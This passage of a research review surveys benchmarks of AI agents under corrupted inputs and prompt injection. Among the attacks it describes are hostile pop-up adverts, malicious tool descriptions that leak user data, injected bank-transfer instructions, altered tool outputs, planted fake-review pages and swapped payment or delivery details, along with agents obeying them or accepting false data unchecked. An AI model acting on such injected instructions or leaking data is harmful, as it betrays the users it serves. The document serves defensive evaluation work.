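### Wrong information and runs of normal length

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) corrupted agents' inputs without trying to steer the agents toward any particular outcome. Each corruption altered one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedure for the task, the context carried over from an earlier conversation, or the tool descriptions. It removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or introduced an error. Ten models attempted all 12 combinations on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. A separate model checked that every altered task kept its goal and remained solvable.

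On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work and gives partial credit, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0, a relative drop of 21.8%. On Toolathlon, it fell from 25.0 to 18.4, a relative drop of 26.4%. Every model scored lower on both benchmarks, though on APEX-Agents the drops ranged from 2.5% for Kimi-K3 to 46.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model ran each unaltered task only once, so the estimates for individual models are imprecise.

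This was barely visible in the length of the runs. In 279 pairs of clean and corrupted runs, the researchers divided the corrupted run's counts of tool calls, turns and tokens by those of the clean run. For every type of corruption and every altered input, the median ratio was between 0.82 and 1.11.

An audit of failures suggests that agents often take no extra steps because they don't notice a problem. The audit covered all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the clean task and failed on the corrupted one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. The most common first error, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the answer. Repeated runs vary enough that a few of the 30 would probably have failed anyway.

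One task asked how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. To get the correct answer, 5,871.6 million dollars, the agent had to multiply the target's earnings of 466 million by the difference between two valuation multiples, 17.1 and 4.5. The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure, multiplied it by 4.5 and reported 2,097.0 million. Comparing what the agent looked up would reveal the missing search, but counting its steps could easily miss it.

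When the user's request is missing information, the agent may have to behave differently from the benign run to succeed. Xu and colleagues expect it to ask for what it needs, which a simulated user then supplies. An agent that carries on as if nothing had changed fails. Omissions from the user's request were by far the most damaging corruption on Toolathlon.

Larger edits did not do more damage either. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, false tool descriptions lowered success by 21.1 percentage points, while adding a fake tool lowered it by 4.3 and removing a real one by 5.3. A tool with a false description still runs without an error message, so the agent gets no warning. But these drops are net losses of only four tasks out of 19, one out of 23 and one out of 19, so the ranking is tentative.

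A different behavioural measure did change along with success in *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which added noise to users' messages and to tool results. The paper tested 24 models on customer-service, shopping and search tasks, and noise lowered success by 20.8% on average relative to the clean tasks. Noise in tool results lowered success more than noise in users' messages. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, for example, GPT-4.1's success rate was 56% without noise, 50% with noisy user messages and 30% with noisy tool results.

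In a sample of 50 trajectories, the researchers also measured *entropy*, which is high when a model is unsure what to write next. Noisy user messages raised it at the first step, whereas noisy tool results kept it high from the middle of the run to the end, so lasting uncertainty accompanied the larger loss. This comparison is between two kinds of noise rather than individual runs, and the paper describes the entropy results as correlational. Its detailed tables also appear to contain copying errors. On one search test, two DeepSeek models and GPT-3.5 have identical results in every column, so the breakdown by type of noise is less reliable than the overall fall.

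### Correct results after a deviation

*AgentNoiseBench* defines a stricter success criterion that helps to count false alarms. A run passes only if the final result is correct and every step is valid:

gated success = 1[correct result] × 1[step 1 valid] × … × 1[step T valid]

The gap between ordinary and gated success is the share of all runs that reach a correct result by a deviated path. A proxy that treated every deviation as a failure would misjudge these runs. The February 2026 version of the paper defines the criterion but gives no figure for the gap.

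The gap could be large even without an attack. If each step independently has a 98% chance of being valid, only 67% of 20-step runs have no invalid step. A rule against deviations and loops would have rejected about half of the successful GraceBench runs, although nobody had interfered with them. To measure what an attack adds, an evaluator would need to compare the gap in benign and adversarial runs. If the gap grows under attack while ordinary success stays the same, agents are recovering from more deviations, and a proxy that counts deviations would wrongly indicate disruption.

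*AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early experiment with hostile adverts, produced something close to this. It placed a pop-up on shopping, forum and classifieds pages that told the agent it had to click "Close AD" to reach the content it needed. Agents attempted 72 tasks three times each. The step counts below are averages over completed tasks only.

| Model and view of the page | Clicked the advert | Success without → with advert | Steps without → with advert |
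|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, page text and screenshot | 93.5% | 44.9% → 45.8% | 5.53 → 7.92 |
| GPT-4o, screenshot with numbered elements | 94.0% | 25.9% → 18.5% | 13.38 → 13.38 |
| Claude 3.7, page text and screenshot | 66.7% | 33.3% → 45.4% | 9.97 → 7.97 |
| Claude 3.5, page text only | 31.5% | 34.3% → 30.6% | 5.97 → 9.96 |

In the first row, nearly every run included a click on the attacker's advert, and completed tasks took 43% more steps, but the success rate hardly changed. In the second row, agents clicked just as often and the number of steps did not change, but the success rate fell by 7.4 points. Across the nine combinations of three models and three page views, the change in success rate has almost no correlation with either the click rate or the change in steps.

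The experiment in the first row also had a third condition, an ordinary coffee advert, which GPT-4o never clicked. Completed tasks took 6.04 steps with this advert. So of the 2.39 steps that the hostile advert added, 0.51 came from having an advert at all and 1.88 came from the hostile wording, including the click itself. The success rate was 45.8% with either advert.

The attack probably did not cause Claude 3.7's 12-point improvement. Its task success rate was 43.1–45.8% with three other hostile adverts, which it clicked in at most 3.2% of runs. This suggests that the 33.3% success rate without an advert was unusually low, either by chance or because something else differed between the conditions.

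The experiment also made recovery easy, because a click closed the advert and left the agent on the same page. A real advert would have taken the agent to a page under the attacker's control, so the results show that agents can recover from a click, but not that clicking a hostile advert is harmless.

### Extra work in successful runs

Recovery can still take many extra tokens. In a case study of Hunyuan-3-High, Xu and colleagues found that successful runs with corrupted inputs used an average of 73% more tokens than successful clean runs. Successes per million tokens, including tokens from failed runs, fell by 44%. The median number of tokens per successful run barely changed, because a few very long runs caused most of the increase. The 73% does not exactly measure the extra tokens needed for the same task, since the set of successful runs differed between the two conditions.

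That increase harms whoever pays the bill, whether or not the task succeeds. The median alone would not have shown it, which is a reason to report the mean and the longest runs as well.

Extra steps and failure can occur in the same run for unrelated reasons. In another AgentPerturb case, notes carried over from an earlier conversation named the wrong document tool and a folder that did not exist. The agent guessed at formats until step 6, when it successfully made a call that the clean run had made at step 2. It made more faulty calls later. Its final answer was also wrong, but a different change to the notes caused that error, so a behavioural proxy would have been right about this run only by coincidence.

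### A malicious tool that helps, and an agent that stops to ask

WebMCP is a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools directly to a visiting agent. In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a hostile script on the page, such as a compromised advertising component, adds its own tools. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and the attacker received the user's data.

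When tool descriptions contained hostile instructions and there was no defence, 69 of 80 attacks succeeded. Agents still completed the user's task in 66 of the 80 runs, compared with 61 of 80 without an attack. At least 55 attacked runs must therefore have both completed the task and leaked the data. Comparing tool calls would have correctly detected a change in these runs, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that the attack had disrupted the user's task.

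The researchers attribute the higher completion rate to a checkout task in which agents followed a fuller sequence of steps because the malicious tool's name fitted the job so well. The effect persisted when they removed the tool's description and left only its name. However, five extra completions out of 80 could easily be chance. The paper gives a p-value of 0.003 for the researchers' explanation without identifying the comparison.

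The apparent effect of a defence still depends on the baseline. With the full defence in place, agents completed 56 of 80 tasks. The defence seems to reduce completions by ten compared with the undefended attack, but the difference is only five compared with runs without an attack. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend measuring task success against a baseline without an attack, which is also the comparison needed to measure disruption.

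In a second experiment, a tool on one page returned text with an instruction to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 16 of 20 runs, and the agent completed the user's task in 19. A partial defence deleted the tool when the agent left the page, but the false instruction stayed in the agent's history. With this defence, the agent completed the task in only 16 of 20 runs, because in the other four it stopped to ask the user to confirm the fabricated transfer.

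An outcome check counts runs in which the agent paused to ask the user a question as failures. They are failures if the agent is working overnight with nobody to answer, but if the user is present, the pause may cause only a short delay. However, the agent had accepted the attacker's story and was asking permission to act on it, so a user who clicked "yes" out of habit would have completed the attack. To classify a pause, an evaluator needs to read the agent's question and know whether someone would have been there to answer it.

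### Altered requests with no detected effect

Some changes affect almost everything an agent reads but have no detectable effect on its results. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) studied small formatting differences between a local test system for coding agents and a competition's official scorer. An early version of the local system attached the wrong role name to tool results. Of 114 requests that Nguyen reconstructed from that system, 106 matched its token counts with the wrong name and none did with the right one. Yet in two passes over 24 tasks, the agent solved 3 and 5 with the wrong name, compared with 4 and 4 on the competition's platform.

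A larger experiment compared the official format with four altered ones on 231 tasks, in 4,620 runs. The largest estimated change in the share of solved tasks was a fall of 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to +0.4. Intervals adjusted for multiple comparisons include falls of up to 5.1 points and gains of up to 3.5.

These intervals rule out a collapse in the success rate, but not a smaller fall that would still matter. The agent used one small model, Gemma 4 E4B, which solves only about one task in five, so a fall of 4.4 points would be more than a fifth of its successes. Tasks that the agent never solves also dilute any effect, because an attack cannot make their results worse. On a separate set of 128 tasks, the unchanged agent failed 83 in all eight attempts. If it could never solve a similar share of the 231 tasks, an overall fall of 2.1 points would mean a fall of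 about 6 points on the tasks that it can sometimes solve.

A distance measure that includes what the agent read would have flagged nearly every run with the wrong role name, just as it flags every run that contains an injection. When an evaluator finds a change in behaviour but no clear change in success, whether that counts as a false alarm depends on the interval for the change in success. Nguyen's wording, "no difference was detected", is a weaker claim than "no effect".

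### Errors, sabotage and attacks with a goal

Losses from corrupted inputs should not be used to estimate the effects of prompt injections, or vice versa. If an accidental error changes a fact that the task depends on, the agent can carry out its usual steps with the wrong fact, and its behaviour may look normal. An injection is usually written to make the agent take an additional action, such as a click, a transfer or a call to a new tool. That action is easier to see, but it is better evidence that the agent was compromised than that its original task was disrupted.

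Neither noise benchmark measures purely random errors. The prompt for AgentPerturb asked a model to write changes that a careless agent would follow and a careful one would notice. *AgentNoiseBench* tuned its noise generator's instructions to do as much damage as possible to a reference agent while keeping the tasks solvable. That is closer to sabotage, where the aim is to make the task fail, so the 20.8% loss probably overstates the effect of ordinary faults on a similar agent.

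The same behavioural change can also deserve a different reading depending on what follows it:

| Behavioural change | What happened to the task | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a corrupted value or skips a necessary lookup | It failed | Evidence of disruption |
| The agent clicks a hostile advert, which closes, and returns to its work | Success rose in some settings and fell in others | Recovery, with any extra steps as process cost |
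| The agent makes many more calls but reaches the right result | It succeeded | Process cost |
| The agent calls a malicious tool and finishes the user's task | It succeeded, and the attacker got the data | Compromise without disruption |
| The agent stops to ask about a suspicious transfer | It was unfinished when the run ended | Disruption if nobody can answer, otherwise caution and a delay |

Only the behaviour in the first row led directly to a wrong result, and it is also the hardest to find by counting steps or tokens. An evaluator who cannot check outcomes can look for it by comparing which sources the agent consulted and which values it passed on. In the invoice task, the evaluator would check whether the agent still opened the supplier's record and whether the account number in the payment came from that record or from the hostile email.

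## Attacks that spoil the result without changing visible behaviour

Tracing an account number back to the supplier's record works only if the agent saw the genuine record. If the vendor lookup returns the attacker's account number, the agent can make its usual five calls, copy the number exactly and pay the wrong person. Comparing steps, tools or tokens would not reveal the attack.

False data is one of several causes of misses, and the evidence for each cause appears in a different part of the run. The last row of the table covers runs that were compromised but not disrupted. A disruption proxy is correct not to flag these runs, so evaluators should count them separately.

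| What happens | In the invoice task | What the evaluator needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returns false data | The vendor lookup gives the attacker's account number | The returned data, and what the genuine tool would have returned |
| The agent repeats a false claim | A supplier briefing recommends a firm because of fake reviews | The claims in the answer, and the independent sources for them |
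| One argument changes | The payment call names the attacker's account | The arguments of calls that spend, send or delete, and the final state |
| The agent adds an errand | It pays the supplier, then forwards the invoice to the attacker | Changes in the final state that the user's task did not require |

### False data from normal calls

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools whose behaviour changes after approval. The agent, which used Qwen2.5-32B, had calculators for mathematics, medicine, unit conversion and scientific computing. The researchers replaced the software behind these tools with altered versions that kept the same names and descriptions, so that 10 of the 77 tools could then return wrong values. The agent attempted 16 tasks in each of four conditions, with genuine or altered tools and with or without a check on the tools' identity.

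To find the damage, they replayed the agent's calls with the same arguments on the genuine tools. If the genuine tool returned a different value, the agent had received a wrong one. Some tools keep state between calls, so the team restarted the servers for each task. They also replayed each task twice and ignored any field that differed between the two replays, because a difference in such a field could occur even if the agent had used the genuine tool.

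| Tools | Identity check | Calls made | Wrong values among calls compared | Tasks with a wrong value | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | No | 1,453 | 0 of 1,388 | 0 of 16 | 1.000 |
| Genuine | Yes | 1,417 | 0 of 1,347 | 0 of 16 | 1.000 |
| Altered | No | 1,575 | 93 of 1,476 | 15 of 16 | 1.000 |
| Altered | Yes | 1,323 | 20 of 1,159 | 9 of 16 | 1.000 |

The zeros in the first two rows are good evidence that the replay itself does not produce mismatches. Task success was 100% in every arm, and a judge model's average rating of how fully the agent completed the tasks was no lower for the corrupted tasks. The number of calls was not a reliable warning sign either. Altered tools raised it by 8% without the identity check and lowered it by 7% with the check, though the agent received wrong values in both cases.

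If fifteen tasks contain a wrong value, fewer than fifteen answers may be wrong, because the agent may not have used the value every time. Replay also finds only the point where an error enters. If the agent uses a wrong result as input to its next call, the genuine tool will return the correct output for that input, and the call will pass.

The identity check runs a tool on up to 512 stored test inputs and compares its answers with those it gave when it was approved. Two altered tools passed because none of their test inputs triggered the change. Replay doesn't have this problem because it uses the agent's own calls, but it needs a trustworthy copy of the tool from the time of the run. Chen and colleagues also monitored 59 tools on real servers for eleven weeks, and 7 changed their answers although their recorded version numbers stayed the same. Three of these were weather tools whose answers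 changed with the weather. A mismatch found weeks later is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

### What agents do with a false result

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested whether agents believe false data. They asked agents questions about small tables and altered the tools' output but not the tables. In one example, the tool correctly found that Store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the altered output shown to the agent listed that amount for Store A. The agent could have discovered the error by checking the table.

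They tested a GPT model in three agent frameworks on 118 tasks. The last two columns cover only exposed runs, in which the agent received an altered result.

| Framework | Success with true results | Success with altered results | Exposed runs | Adopted the false answer without checking or objecting | Checked or objected, then answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 101 | 37.6% | 33% |
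| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 87 | 52.9% | 15% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 101 | 26.7% | 32% |

An audit found that some alterations had changed the wrong number. Excluding these raises the rates of unchecked adoption slightly, to 38.4%, 55.4% and 29.0%.

Two human annotators separately labelled 77 exposed runs from a mixture of methods, some of which gave the agent a second attempt or told it to check. Three of their six labels are relevant here:

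- *Adoption* means that the final answer matches the false result. This happened in 14 runs (18%).
- *Detection* means that the final answer points out a specific conflict or likely error. This happened in 1 run.
- *Validation* means that the agent made a new tool call that produced relevant evidence. This happened in 64 runs (83%). Merely describing a result as verified does not count.

With a single attempt and no instruction to check, Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the result in only 3% of exposed runs on numerical tasks, but in 76% of exposed runs on tasks about labels and the meaning of columns. The 83% should therefore not be taken as the rate for an ordinary agent.

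At least 59 of the 64 runs with a validation step ended with the correct answer. In ten of the 14 runs where the agent adopted the false data, it did so without any check or objection. A proxy that counts extra calls would therefore tend to flag runs where the agent still got the right answer and pass runs where it accepted the false data. Comparing final answers would work much better here, since the questions have definite answers and the agents nearly always got them right when the data was true.

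A check helps only if it returns true data. In another experiment, Tao and Yin let later results be false too, and agents adopted the false answer after validation in 101 of 1,054 exposed runs. In 78 of those, every relevant check had also returned altered data. An evaluator who sees an agent look something up twice should find out whether the second lookup used an independent source. In all of these experiments, both lookups used the same underlying tables.

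### False claims in a normal-looking report

Comparing answers is harder when the user asks for a recommendation, because two runs without an attack may recommend different products. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang et al., 2026) describes a Chinese consumer-protection programme that invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then recommended the tracker.

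Their own experiment gave ten models 120 shopping questions and a searchable collection of web pages. The *clean condition* contained 72,039 real pages. Each of the three attack levels added 770 pages promoting invented brands. The levels used the same brands and false claims and differed only in how the pages presented them. An agent counted as fooled if it encountered an invented brand and its final answer recommended that brand, even weakly. The percentages below are simple averages over the ten models.

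| Condition | Presentation of the false claim | Fooled, standard prompt | Fooled, prompt warning about unreliable pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Level 1 | A bare assertion, often in a personal or community post | 43% | 29% |
| Level 2 | The same claim within a natural-looking guide, ranking or review | 48% | 36% |
| Level 3 | The same claim with apparent support from ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback | 51% | 39% |

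The order of the levels does not hold for every model. Kimi-K3, for example, was fooled slightly more often at level 1 than at level 3 under the standard prompt.

With the warning, agents were fooled ten percentage points more often at level 3 than at level 1, but they made an independent check in 17% of runs at every level. An evaluator comparing how often agents checked would have concluded that the three levels were equally harmful. A check counted only if the agent searched for confirmation of the specific brand and then opened a new page that the attacker had not planted. Under the standard prompt, agents did this in only about 2% of runs.

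The clean condition has no invented brands to recommend, so Bi and colleagues report how useful its answers were, on a scale from 0 to 2. The judge model that scored usefulness had no information about which brands were fake. It gave all ten models higher scores under attack than in the clean condition, by 0.21 to 0.42 points with the standard prompt. These scores don't show that the false pages improved the advice, because the judge may have favoured confident recommendations with plenty of apparent evidence, which the attacker supplied. To catch this kind of failure, an evaluator has to extract the claims from the answer and trace each one to a source that doesn't depend on the planted pages.

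Bi and colleagues also tried to measure whether agents recover after believing a false claim. Scoring recovery requires a message before the final answer that shows the agent accepted the claim. The records for GPT-5.6 Sol contained its tool calls and final answers but none of its intermediate reasoning, so a run in which it believed in a fake brand and later rejected it would look the same as one in which it never believed in the brand. The researchers therefore left its recovery score blank instead of entering a zero. They could still score its final answers, which recommended fake brands in 33–48% of exposed runs under the standard prompt.

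An attack may leave an agent's actions unchanged, as in the form-filling runs where only the final message differed. The agent's reasoning is one of the few places where a false belief might show before the report is finished, so evaluators comparing behaviour lose that evidence when the reasoning is hidden.

### How often failed runs look irregular

StakeBench labels the result and the behaviour separately, so it directly tests whether failed runs look abnormal. *Who Pays the Price?* describes the benchmark's 22 attack templates, each adapted to 12 product categories on a simulated shopping site. Two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each attempted all 264 cases three times with each of two models, for a total of 3,168 attacked runs.

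A GPT-5 judge read each trajectory and the final state of the site, then assigned up to three yes-or-no labels:

- *Attack success*: the agent carried out the attacker's goal, not merely discussed it.
- *Task deviation*: the agent failed to complete the user's task or materially changed it.
- *Behavioural irregularity*: the agent looped, navigated erratically, contradicted itself, ran out of steps or showed similar pathological behaviour.

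In 1,296 of the runs, the attacker wrote directly in the user's request. These runs have no task-deviation label because no original request remained to deviate from. The other 1,872 runs used indirect injections, mostly in product reviews.

| Agent and model, indirect injections | Attack success | Task deviation | Irregularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | 41.7% | 22.9% | 3.8% |
| NanoBrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 37.0% | 9.8% |
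| BrowserUse, GPT-5 | 53.0% | 19.2% | 4.9% |
| BrowserUse, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 45.3% | 28.8% |
| All four | 54.3% | 31.1% | 11.9% |

Attack success and task deviation together define four regimes. The paper gives the two rates for every template and agent, but not how often both labels applied to the same run, so the share of each regime can only be narrowed to a range. If 30 of 36 runs had a successful attack and 10 deviated from the task, for instance, between 4 and 10 runs did both. Adding up these limits over all 52 combinations of template, agent and model gives the following ranges:

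| Regime | Attack success | Task deviation | Share of the 1,872 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust behaviour | No | No | 22–33% |
| Stealthy parasitism | Yes | No | 35–47% |
| Misaligned disruption | No | Yes | 12–24% |
| Compounded failure | Yes | Yes | 8–19% |

The same method shows that at least 64% of the runs that deviated from the task had no irregularity label. In one template, the user asked the agent to write its own review of a product based on recent comments, and a planted review falsely claimed that the product was contaminated. NanoBrowser with GPT-5 deviated from the task in 30 of 36 runs, and the judge found none of the 36 irregular.

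In a subset of 180 runs per agent-model pair, the attacks raised task deviation by 16–27 points compared with attack-free runs. Irregularity rose by only 1–5 points in three of the four pairs, and by 15 points for BrowserUse with Gemini.

The 64% is the miss rate for StakeBench's irregularity labels, not for every behavioural proxy. An agent that places three orders instead of one, without looping or getting confused, has no irregularity by StakeBench's definition, but its edit distance from a benign run would be large. The labels are also less reliable than their 88% agreement with human annotators suggests. The judge that assigned them flagged only about one run in ten. If the annotators flagged a similar share, a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with them about 90% of the time.

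Attacks that resembled the user's task succeeded more often and were harder to see, so ranking these attacks by how irregular the agent's behaviour looked would put the less successful ones first. When the attacker promoted a product in the category the user wanted, the attack succeeded in 71% of BrowserUse's runs and 79% of NanoBrowser's, with irregularity of 11% and 4%. When the attacker's goal was something other than a purchase, success fell to 6% and 28%, while irregularity rose to 26% and 17%.

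### One altered argument

The payee swap had a distance of zero on every measure based on tool names. StakeBench has a close equivalent in which a planted review tells the agent to change the delivery address or another detail of an order. In one version, NanoBrowser with Gemini made the change and placed the order in 30 of 36 runs. The judge labelled only 4 of those 36 runs irregular.

It labelled none of them as task deviation. Across both versions of this attack and all four pairs, at least 148 runs ended with an order altered to suit the attacker but were not labelled as task deviation. StakeBench classes these runs as stealthy parasitism. However, a user whose parcel goes to a stranger's address would call the task a failure, and it counts as disrupted under the definition used here. The true share of compromise without disruption is therefore probably lower than 35–47%, and the share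 of disrupted tasks higher than 31%.

Some purchase tasks are harder to classify because the user allows the agent to buy a different product if reviews recommend it. An agent that buys the attacker's product because of a fake review has followed the user's instructions but relied on false evidence. StakeBench counts the task as completed, but an evaluator would need to judge the product itself to determine whether it suits the user.

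An attacker may not even need to write an instruction. StakeBench reports a small experiment in which BrowserUse with GPT-5 was asked to choose the best of three packs of Diet Pepsi. When false promotional signs, such as a bestseller badge, were added to the picture of the 15-pack and the page showed no ratings, the agent chose that pack in 23 of 30 runs, up from 3 of 30 without the signs. A low rating for the 15-pack reduced this to 7 of 30. Such an attack may change only one argument, the product, in an otherwise ordinary purchase.

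If the address never varies in benign runs, comparing the tool-call arguments from one benign run and one attacked run would reveal the change. The choice of pack varies even without an attack, so an evaluator needs repeated runs to tell a shift from chance. If the attacker has edited a saved address or supplier, the evaluator also has to read the finished order or payment record, which is part of the final state.

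### An errand added to a completed task

In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attacker could get a computer-use agent to carry out the attacker's goal while still completing the user's task. They tested agents on 50 cases, with attack goals such as deleting files, changing permissions and sending out data. Programs inspected the machine afterwards, and an attack counted only if the agent had also completed the user's task in the same run. With up to ten attempts per case, attacks succeeded in 28% of cases against Gemini 3.5 Flash, 54% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 24% against the newer Claude Opus 4.8.

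Those are shares of cases in which at least one attempt worked, so the success rate per attempt is lower. When the attacker achieved its goal, the agent also completed the user's task in 87.5–100% of cases, depending on the model. The attack system was searching for attacks that achieved both, so an attacker who doesn't care about the user's task might disrupt it more often.

To catch these runs without counting them as disrupted tasks, an evaluator needs separate checks for the user's task and for side effects such as deleted files, changed permissions and messages sent to new addresses.

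A malicious tool can return the right answer to the agent while copying the user's data to an outside server. The agent's calls, arguments and answer are still correct, and replaying the calls against the genuine tool reveals no mismatch. The leak would appear only in a record of the tool's own network traffic.

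## Checking the proxy against a small set of known results

A proxy that misses some attacks can still be useful if the evaluator knows how many it misses. Tracing the payments in all 1,000 pairs of invoice runs is impractical, but the evaluator could trace them in 100 pairs by comparing the payment records with the suppliers' accounts. The evaluator can then measure how often the proxy is wrong in those 100 pairs and use that error rate to correct the estimate for all 1,000.

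Here a pair counts as *disrupted* if the benign run succeeded and the adversarial run failed. Ordinary variation flips some results in each direction, so the evaluator has to check both runs and also count the pairs in which only the adversarial run succeeded.

### Choosing which pairs to check

The checked pairs should be a random draw from the whole set, including pairs that the proxy did not flag, because checking only flagged pairs can't reveal what the proxy missed. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used a judge model to find customer-service runs that reached the right result by improper means, such as inventing a policy. They then read all 131 such runs from the airline tasks and confirmed 94–95% of them for each of three agents. That percentage is the share of flags that were right, so it doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed.

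If a task has several pairs, drawing one pair from each of many tasks is better than drawing several from a few. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a study of agents that do each other favours, drew 50 of 400 trajectories at random and one task from each, so that no trajectory contributed two related cases. Two of the researchers labelled all 50 from the raw transcripts and settled their disagreements without looking at the judge model's labels. In *ANCHOR* (2026), annotators labelled 100 runs without seeing the automatic verdicts, and their labels matched 87 of those verdicts (95% interval 79.0% to 92.2%). The checker of the invoice runs should not see the proxy's flags or, if possible, know which run contained the attack.

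The checked pairs must also not have been used to develop the proxy. In *ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday online tasks, the researchers corrected a judge's instructions wherever it disagreed with human verdicts, then retested it on the same runs. This is a sensible way to improve a judge, but its agreement on those runs will overstate its accuracy on others. A proxy's accuracy will also be overstated if an evaluator sets the threshold for "too many extra steps" using the same pairs later used to validate it.

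Suppose the evaluator checks 100 pairs and gets these counts:

| | Disrupted | Not disrupted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| **Not flagged** | 4 | 68 | 72 |
| **Total** | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The proxy missed 4 of 18 disruptions (22%) and raised false alarms on 14 of the other 82 pairs (17%). The miss rate is very imprecise because it is based on only 18 pairs. Its 95% interval runs from about 6% to 48%.

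The totals can also hide differences between attacks. Suppose 12 of the 18 disruptions came from hostile links and 6 from false tool data, and the proxy caught all 12 link disruptions but only 2 of the others. Its overall miss rate would still be 22%, but it would miss most of the disruptions from false data. Even the perfect score on links wouldn't prove that the proxy is reliable there, since a proxy that misses one disruption in five would catch 12 in a row about 7% of the time.

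Breaking the results down by agent matters for a similar reason, but a single agreement rate for each agent is a poor way to do it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) compares a judge model's verdicts with human ones on two computer-use agents. They agreed on 42 of 43 tasks for the first agent and 33 of 37 for the second. All five errors were successes that the judge had marked as failures. It missed 1 of the first agent's 5 successes and 4 of the second's 15, which are similar rates given such small numbers. The agreement rates make the judge seem much worse on the second agent because that agent succeeded more often, giving the judge more chances to make this mistake. The judge still lowered the second agent's success rate more, by 11 points compared with 2 for the first.

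### Why most flags can be wrong

A proxy with respectable error rates can produce mostly false alarms when disruption is rare. Suppose an attack disrupts 10% of pairs, and the proxy flags 80% of those and 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 pairs, it correctly flags 80 of the 100 disrupted ones and wrongly flags 270 of the other 900. The share of flags that are right is

P(disrupted | flagged) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 0.23

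Disruption occurred in only 23% of flagged pairs, and an evaluator who reported the flag rate as the disruption rate would give 35% instead of 10%. The proxy is still useful for deciding where to look first, because disruption occurred in only 3% of unflagged pairs (20 of 650).

The 23% figure is specific to this attack. If a stronger attack disrupted 40% of pairs and the proxy's error rates stayed the same, 64% of the proxy's flags would be correct.

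With known error rates, the evaluator can work backwards from the flag rate:

disruption rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.35 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.30) = 0.10, which is correct. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the measured error rates. If the evaluator had measured the false alarm rate as 33% instead of 30%, the estimate would be about 4%. Error rates are only as precise as the study that measured them, and those measured on another agent or attack may be off by far more than three points.

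### Correcting the average with checked cases

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids borrowed error rates by correcting the proxy's average with outcomes from the same test. Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed it in 2023 for any situation with a few trustworthy labels and many cheap predictions. For a proxy that flags pairs, the simplest version is

estimate = flag rate in all pairs + (disruption rate in checked pairs − flag rate in checked pairs)

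Suppose the proxy flags 30% of all 1,000 pairs. In the checked sample above, it flagged 28% and the attack disrupted 18%, so the proxy was 10 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 30% − 10% = 20%.

That is slightly more than the 18% in the checked sample, because the sample happened to contain fewer flagged pairs than the whole set. The formula assumes that two more points of flags mean two more points of disruption, which is too generous when half of the flags are false alarms. A weight λ reduces the adjustment. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the weighted estimate as

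θ̂ = (λ/U) Σ g(unchecked) + (1/L) Σ [Z − λg](checked)

where g is the proxy's reading, Z the checked outcome, U the number of unchecked pairs and L the number of checked ones. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the proxy is badly biased, because whatever bias the first term adds, the second subtracts. This version averages the proxy over the 900 unchecked pairs, of which it flagged 272 (30.2%), so at λ = 1 the estimate is 20.2% instead of 20%. The table uses all 1,000 pairs.

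| Weight on the proxy | Estimated disruption | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (checked pairs only) | 18% | 3.8 points |
| 0.5 | 19% | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 20% | 4.1 points |

Giving the proxy full weight makes the estimate *less* precise than using the 100 checked pairs alone. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this weakness in the original method and fixes it by choosing the weight λ from the data. In this example the best weight is a little under 0.5. At that weight, the proxy adds as much precision as checking about 30 more pairs, and a more accurate proxy would add more. The gain is worthwhile if each check takes an hour, but it is hardly a substitute for checking.

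The method can also handle changes in both directions. The evaluator sets Z to 1 if only the benign run succeeded, −1 if only the adversarial run did, and 0 otherwise. The average of Z is the net fall in the success rate. For instance, if 5 of the 82 undisrupted pairs succeeded only under attack, the net fall in the checked sample is 13 points rather than 18.

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average over the population from which the checked pairs were drawn, not individual flags. An evaluator who uses earlier results to choose which pairs to check next needs a modified formula. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops one for ranking language models, and cites a growing number of evaluations that combine judge models' verdicts with human feedback. Replacing the judge's verdict with a behavioural proxy and the human rating with a traced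 payment requires little change to the mathematics. The method saves more checking when the proxy follows the outcome closely, but behaviour and success are only weakly linked in ordinary runs, which suggests modest savings in injection tests.

### When some results stay unresolved

Even a careful check may not settle a result, for example because a supplier doesn't reply or nobody saved the final state. Suppose that out of 200 adversarial runs, 90 succeeded, 50 failed and 60 remain unresolved. The success rate could be anywhere from 45% (90/200), if all 60 failed, to 75% (150/200), if all 60 succeeded.

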